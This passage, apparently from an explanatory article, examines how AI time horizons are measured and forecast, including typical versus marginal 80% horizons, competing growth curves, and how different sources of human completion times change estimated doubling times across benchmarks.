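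That difference gives an "80% horizon" two possible meanings. The "typical" horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a task picked at random. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on the average one-hour task, but half of all one-hour tasks are three units of log-odds easier and half are three units harder. It then succeeds on 99% of the easier tasks and 17% of the harder ones, or 58% overall. Its typical horizon is one hour, but its marginal horizon must be much shorter. If the agent instead had a 50% chance on the average one-hour task, it would succeed on 95% of the easier tasks and 5% of the harder ones, which still averages 50%, so the typical and marginal 50% horizons are the same.

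For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the post gives a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes. The author concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by about an order of magnitude.

METR researchers disputed this in the comments. They argued that their curve uses every task at each length, hard or easy, so the spread in difficulty already flattens it and their figure should be closer to the marginal horizon. The author conceded that METR does not calculate the typical horizon, but maintained that its method does not properly calculate the marginal one either.

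Human baselines may explain much of the disagreement. The joint model treats all recorded lengths as exact, so a task whose length a researcher misestimated looks unusually easy or hard for its length. This exaggerates the spread in difficulty and shortens the marginal horizon. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model that separated measured lengths from estimated ones. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, whereas the joint model's were many times shorter. The order-of-magnitude claim is therefore doubtful until someone properly models the errors in human times.

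Typical and marginal horizons differ by an almost constant factor, so the choice between them hardly affects growth. Assuming exponential growth, the post forecasts an 80% horizon of one month in February 2029 for the typical version and October 2030 for the marginal one. At 4.3 months per doubling, that 20-month gap corresponds to a factor of about 25, close to the ratio of 21 minutes to 0.8 minutes.

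### Why several shapes of growth fit

The same post fitted four trends in ability to the TH1.1 data. A straight line means that horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off. The four trends predicted left-out data too similarly to choose between them, but they gave clearly different forecasts for the 50% horizon.

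| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

About two years of data cannot distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Suppose one trend has a constant doubling time of 4.3 months, while the other's doubling time falls steadily from 5.2 months to 3.7 over the two years. If the trends agree at the start and end of that period, they never differ by more than a quarter of a doubling in between. Individual horizons are uncertain by about a factor of two, so this difference is easy to miss. Five years after that period, the accelerating trend is eight doublings ahead.

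A longer history only partly helps to choose between curves. In the original paper, an exponential accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithms of the horizons since 2019, while a straight line through the horizons in hours fitted badly. One of the METR commenters expected the older data to favour an exponential or a slightly faster power law. When the post's author added the older models, the four scores were still close, but a bend appeared around Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve fitted well. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* treats that bend as a one-time change in the growth rate. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets.

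One version of the joint model used a trend in which the time horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. The estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. Kwa thinks horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, since a system that can do any task people can do would have no upper limit on its horizon. Kwa also warns that forecasts depend heavily on how fast growth accelerates. In one timelines model, changing that parameter alone moves the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

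## Growth rates from other sources of human times

METR's baseliners timed only METR's tasks, so researchers who apply the method to other tasks need human times from other sources. They have used exam schedules, competition records, workers' own reports and language models' estimates. They generally find exponential growth, but their doubling times range from under three months to about 20 months. The projects also use different tasks and AI models, so differences in the human times can explain only part of that range.

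### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks without running new experiments. Most public leaderboards give one overall score per model, which isn't enough to estimate both a horizon and a steepness. For those benchmarks METR assumed a steepness of 0.6, its average on METR's own tasks, and looked for the horizon h at which the predicted score matched the real one:

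score = average over tasks of c + (1 − c) × σ(0.6 × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here c is the chance of guessing correctly, for example one quarter on a question with four options.

The assumed steepness affects the measured growth rate. Suppose every task takes people an hour and the best score rises from 50% to 80%. With a steepness of 0.6, the horizon grows from one hour to five, or 2.3 doublings. If the correct steepness is 1.2, the horizon grows to only 2.2 hours, and the true doubling time is twice the measured one. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, where the shortcut gave faster growth than a fit to the separate easy, medium and hard scores. On METR's own suite, the shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of the original ones.

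The human times came from very different places:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Thomas Kwa's own times on a sample of problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Assumed from the exam's three hours for 15 questions |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | Average of two experts' times |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | Length of human demonstrations |
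| Tesla FSD | Driving | Distance between human interventions, at assumed speeds |

Horizons in software, mathematics and science were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind those fields. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

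The finding of exponential growth therefore doesn't depend on the completion times of METR's contractors. But the horizon lengths from these other sources can't confirm METR's, because nobody knows how a two-hour horizon on software should translate to computer use or science questions.

The doubling times also depend on how METR handled human failures. For some benchmarks, it divided each task's length by the human success rate to get the expected total time until somebody succeeds. On OSWorld it used the same rate, 72%, for every task, so the adjustment raised all horizons by 38% and did not change their growth rate. On Mock AIME, the assumed success rate fell from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last, so the adjustment lengthened the first question by about 2% and the last tenfold, which can change the doubling time.

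If the last question is also the longest, this adjustment widens the range of human times from fivefold to 49-fold, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. By the stretch rule, that shortens the doubling time by a factor of about 2.4, so METR's figure of roughly three months for Mock AIME would have been about seven months without the adjustment. METR did not make the adjustment on its own suite, so the two growth rates follow different conventions.

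### Three sets of times for cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, three projects obtained human times for broadly similar work. Peters (2025), in *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, combined five benchmarks whose tasks ranged from half a second to 25 hours. For Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition problems, Peters mostly used the time the first team took to solve each problem. Peters, a software engineer, estimated most of the other task lengths with help from a language model.

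The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, 2026). Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, ran a study with ten professional security experts (The Decoder, *ai offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*).

| Project | Horizon | Doubling time |
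|---|---|---|
| Peters | 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025 | About 5 months since 2019 |
| AISI | 16 minutes at 80% success for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 months since 2024 |

The recent growth rates from AISI and Lyptus are close, and AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons over about the same period. But the growth rates from Peters and Lyptus since 2019 differ by a factor of two. AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months three months later. The later estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out.

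The time horizons themselves are much harder to combine. Going from Peters's 6 minutes for 2025 to Lyptus's three hours for early 2026 would require almost five doublings in about ten months, or one every two months. Neither project measured growth nearly that fast, so most of the apparent jump must come from differences in tasks, human times and how each project ran the models.

Peters suggested that elite competition teams work much faster than METR's contractors, which could explain a large part of the tenfold gap between the 6-minute horizon and METR's horizon of about an hour. *BRIDGE* offers some evidence against this. It predicted human times for Cybench from AI results, using METR's human times as the scale, and 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the first team's time. This suggests that a Cybench problem is about as hard for AI agents as a METR task that takes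 a contractor as long as the problem took the first team.

The test covered only problems that at least one model had solved, so it provides little evidence about the hardest ones. Still, it makes other explanations for the gap more likely, such as Peters's rough estimates for the other benchmarks or the limit of 15 to 25 tool calls per attempt.

### Asking language models how long people take

WeirdML consists of 17 unusual machine-learning tasks, such as recognising a shape among scattered points. Paying people to attempt them was too expensive, so *WeirdML Time Horizons* (2026) used four language models to predict how long a median AI researcher without AI help would need to reach each of five scores, from 25% to 95%. Each score on each task then counted as a separate task with its own length.

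The horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). METR's doubling time for models since 2023 is 131 days, or 4.3 months. These horizons were several times longer than METR's.

The four language models' time estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. As a partial test, the author had estimated the times for three tasks before looking at the models' answers. The author's estimates were about a third as long as the models' for a score of 25% and an eighth as long for a score of 95%. Recalibrating all the lengths to the author's estimates reduced the horizons by similar factors and raised the doubling time to 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8).

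This recalibration changed only the human times, so it directly tests their effect. Dividing GPT-4's horizon by three and Opus 4.6's by eight removes 1.4 of the 6.6 doublings between them, which would lengthen the doubling time by 28%. In the full fit, it lengthened by only 19%. Both sets of human times are guesses, however, so the test measures how sensitive the growth rate is to them but cannot establish which doubling time is right.

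Separate fits of GPT-5's results for low, medium and high scores gave shorter horizons for high scores, and recalibration widened the difference. The horizons should have matched if human time measured difficulty equally well at all score levels. The wider difference does not prove that the original times were better, because reaching 95% may require an insight that a person has fairly quickly and an AI model doesn't, while reaching 50% may require a lot of routine code, which AI writes easily.

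The estimates may not be independent of AI performance either. The prompts included programs that language models had written for the task, along with their results, to show how difficult each score was to reach. If an estimator predicted that people would need a long time to reach a score because it was difficult for models, the predicted human time would partly reflect difficulty for AI.

There is also no standard correction for such estimates, and their errors differ between benchmarks. In *BRIDGE*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 predicted human times that were too close together on SWE-bench Verified, which would make growth look too slow. On Cybench, all their predictions were too long. On WeirdML, the author suspects that the models overestimated the longest times most, which would make growth look too fast.

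*BRIDGE* estimates time horizons without collecting new human times. Its horizons reached about two hours and doubled about every six months, which it presents as independent validation of METR's trend. Some of the AI results come from other benchmarks, but the conversion from difficulty to human time, a factor of 2.26 per unit of difficulty, comes from METR's data. If METR's recorded times for long tasks were too high, this factor would also be too high, and the error would carry over to *BRIDGE*'s growth rate.

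### Doubling times that differ for other reasons

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) reports the fastest growth in ordinary office work. The length of task the best models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. The study used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupations. Workers with relevant experience reported how long examples of the tasks take and rated answers from 41 language models. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

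Success depended much less on task length than on METR's suite. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 in METR's original data. When the curve is this flat, a small improvement at every length moves its crossing point a long way. The doubling time is

0.30 × steepness / monthly gain in log-odds

where the steepness is the drop in log-odds per tenfold increase in length, and 0.30 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. With METR's steepness and the same monthly gain, the doubling time would be 10.8 months instead of 2.7. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

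The flat curve has an even larger effect on the level of the time horizon. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks. Extending the curve to 50% gives a horizon of roughly 47 hours, whereas METR put GPT-4o, released that May, at 9 minutes. Neither figure can be used to correct the other, because the types of work and the standards of success are too different.

Errors in the workers' reported times may explain some of the curve's flatness. Most of the tasks take between one and ten hours, so errors account for more of the variation in reported times than they would across METR's much wider range. If errors accounted for a third of the variance in the logarithms of the reported times, the correct curve would be about 1.5 times as steep and the doubling time would be about four months. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the reported times would typically have to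 be off by a factor of 5.5 for the correct curve to be as steep as METR's, which they consider implausible. They think the nature of the tasks matters more.

The standard of success also changes the growth rate. When Mertens and colleagues counted only answers better than an average worker's as successes, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months for the same tasks and human times.

### Retiming the same problems

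To isolate the effect of human times, an analyst has to keep the tasks and AI results fixed and change only the times. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) did this for three models. The Project Euler website publishes mathematical problems to be solved with a computer program and records how long after publication each person submits the correct answer. The paper used 50 recent problems and took the geometric mean of the five fastest times as each problem's length. The best models' horizons were between 2.5 and 4.3 hours, and the leading model's horizon doubled about every 75 days.

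They then recalculated three horizons with different numbers of solvers:

| Solvers counted | Average problem length | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest 1 | 0.26 hours | 2.7 hours | 2.7 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Fastest 5 | 0.43 hours | 4.3 hours | 3.4 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Fastest 10 | 0.62 hours | 7.2 hours | 4.3 hours | 4.0 hours |
| Fastest 50 | 3.25 hours | 107 hours | 37.5 hours | 44.9 hours |

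Measuring human time by the fastest 50 solvers instead of the single fastest makes the average problem 12.5 times longer. The increase varies between problems, so the models' horizons grow by different factors: 40 for GPT-5.4, 26 for Gemini and 14 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 have equal horizons under one measure and differ by almost a factor of three under the other, although both measures use the same model answers.

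Much of the increase isn't time spent working, because the clock starts when the problem appears and the fiftieth solver may have begun hours or days later. Holmes and Schmitt chose five solvers to limit this effect while avoiding the noise of a single solver's time. The horizons are also sensitive because only three or four of the 50 problems are longer than any of these models' horizons, even when length is based on the five fastest times.

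Holmes and Schmitt did not recalculate the doubling time, but a rough estimate is possible. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4, the leading horizon grew 47-fold in 345 days, or 5.6 doublings. Switching from five solvers to 50 multiplies GPT-5.4's horizon by 25 and the average problem's length by 7.6. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's horizon rose only as much as the average problem's length, the leading horizon would have doubled 7.3 times, and the doubling time would fall from 75 days to about 57. With ten solvers instead of 50, the same calculation gives 72 days.

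AI use by the human solvers could bias the measured growth rate in the other direction. Holmes and Schmitt warn that some of the fastest times, especially on newer problems, may come from people working with AI. The newest models attempted the whole set, but evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped at a problem published in November 2025. If AI help shortened the human times mainly on later problems, it would lower the newest models' horizons most, understating their progress. Refitting every model on the problems they all attempted, once with the five fastest times and once with the ten fastest, would remove the difference in problem sets and directly measure how the choice of times affects the doubling time.
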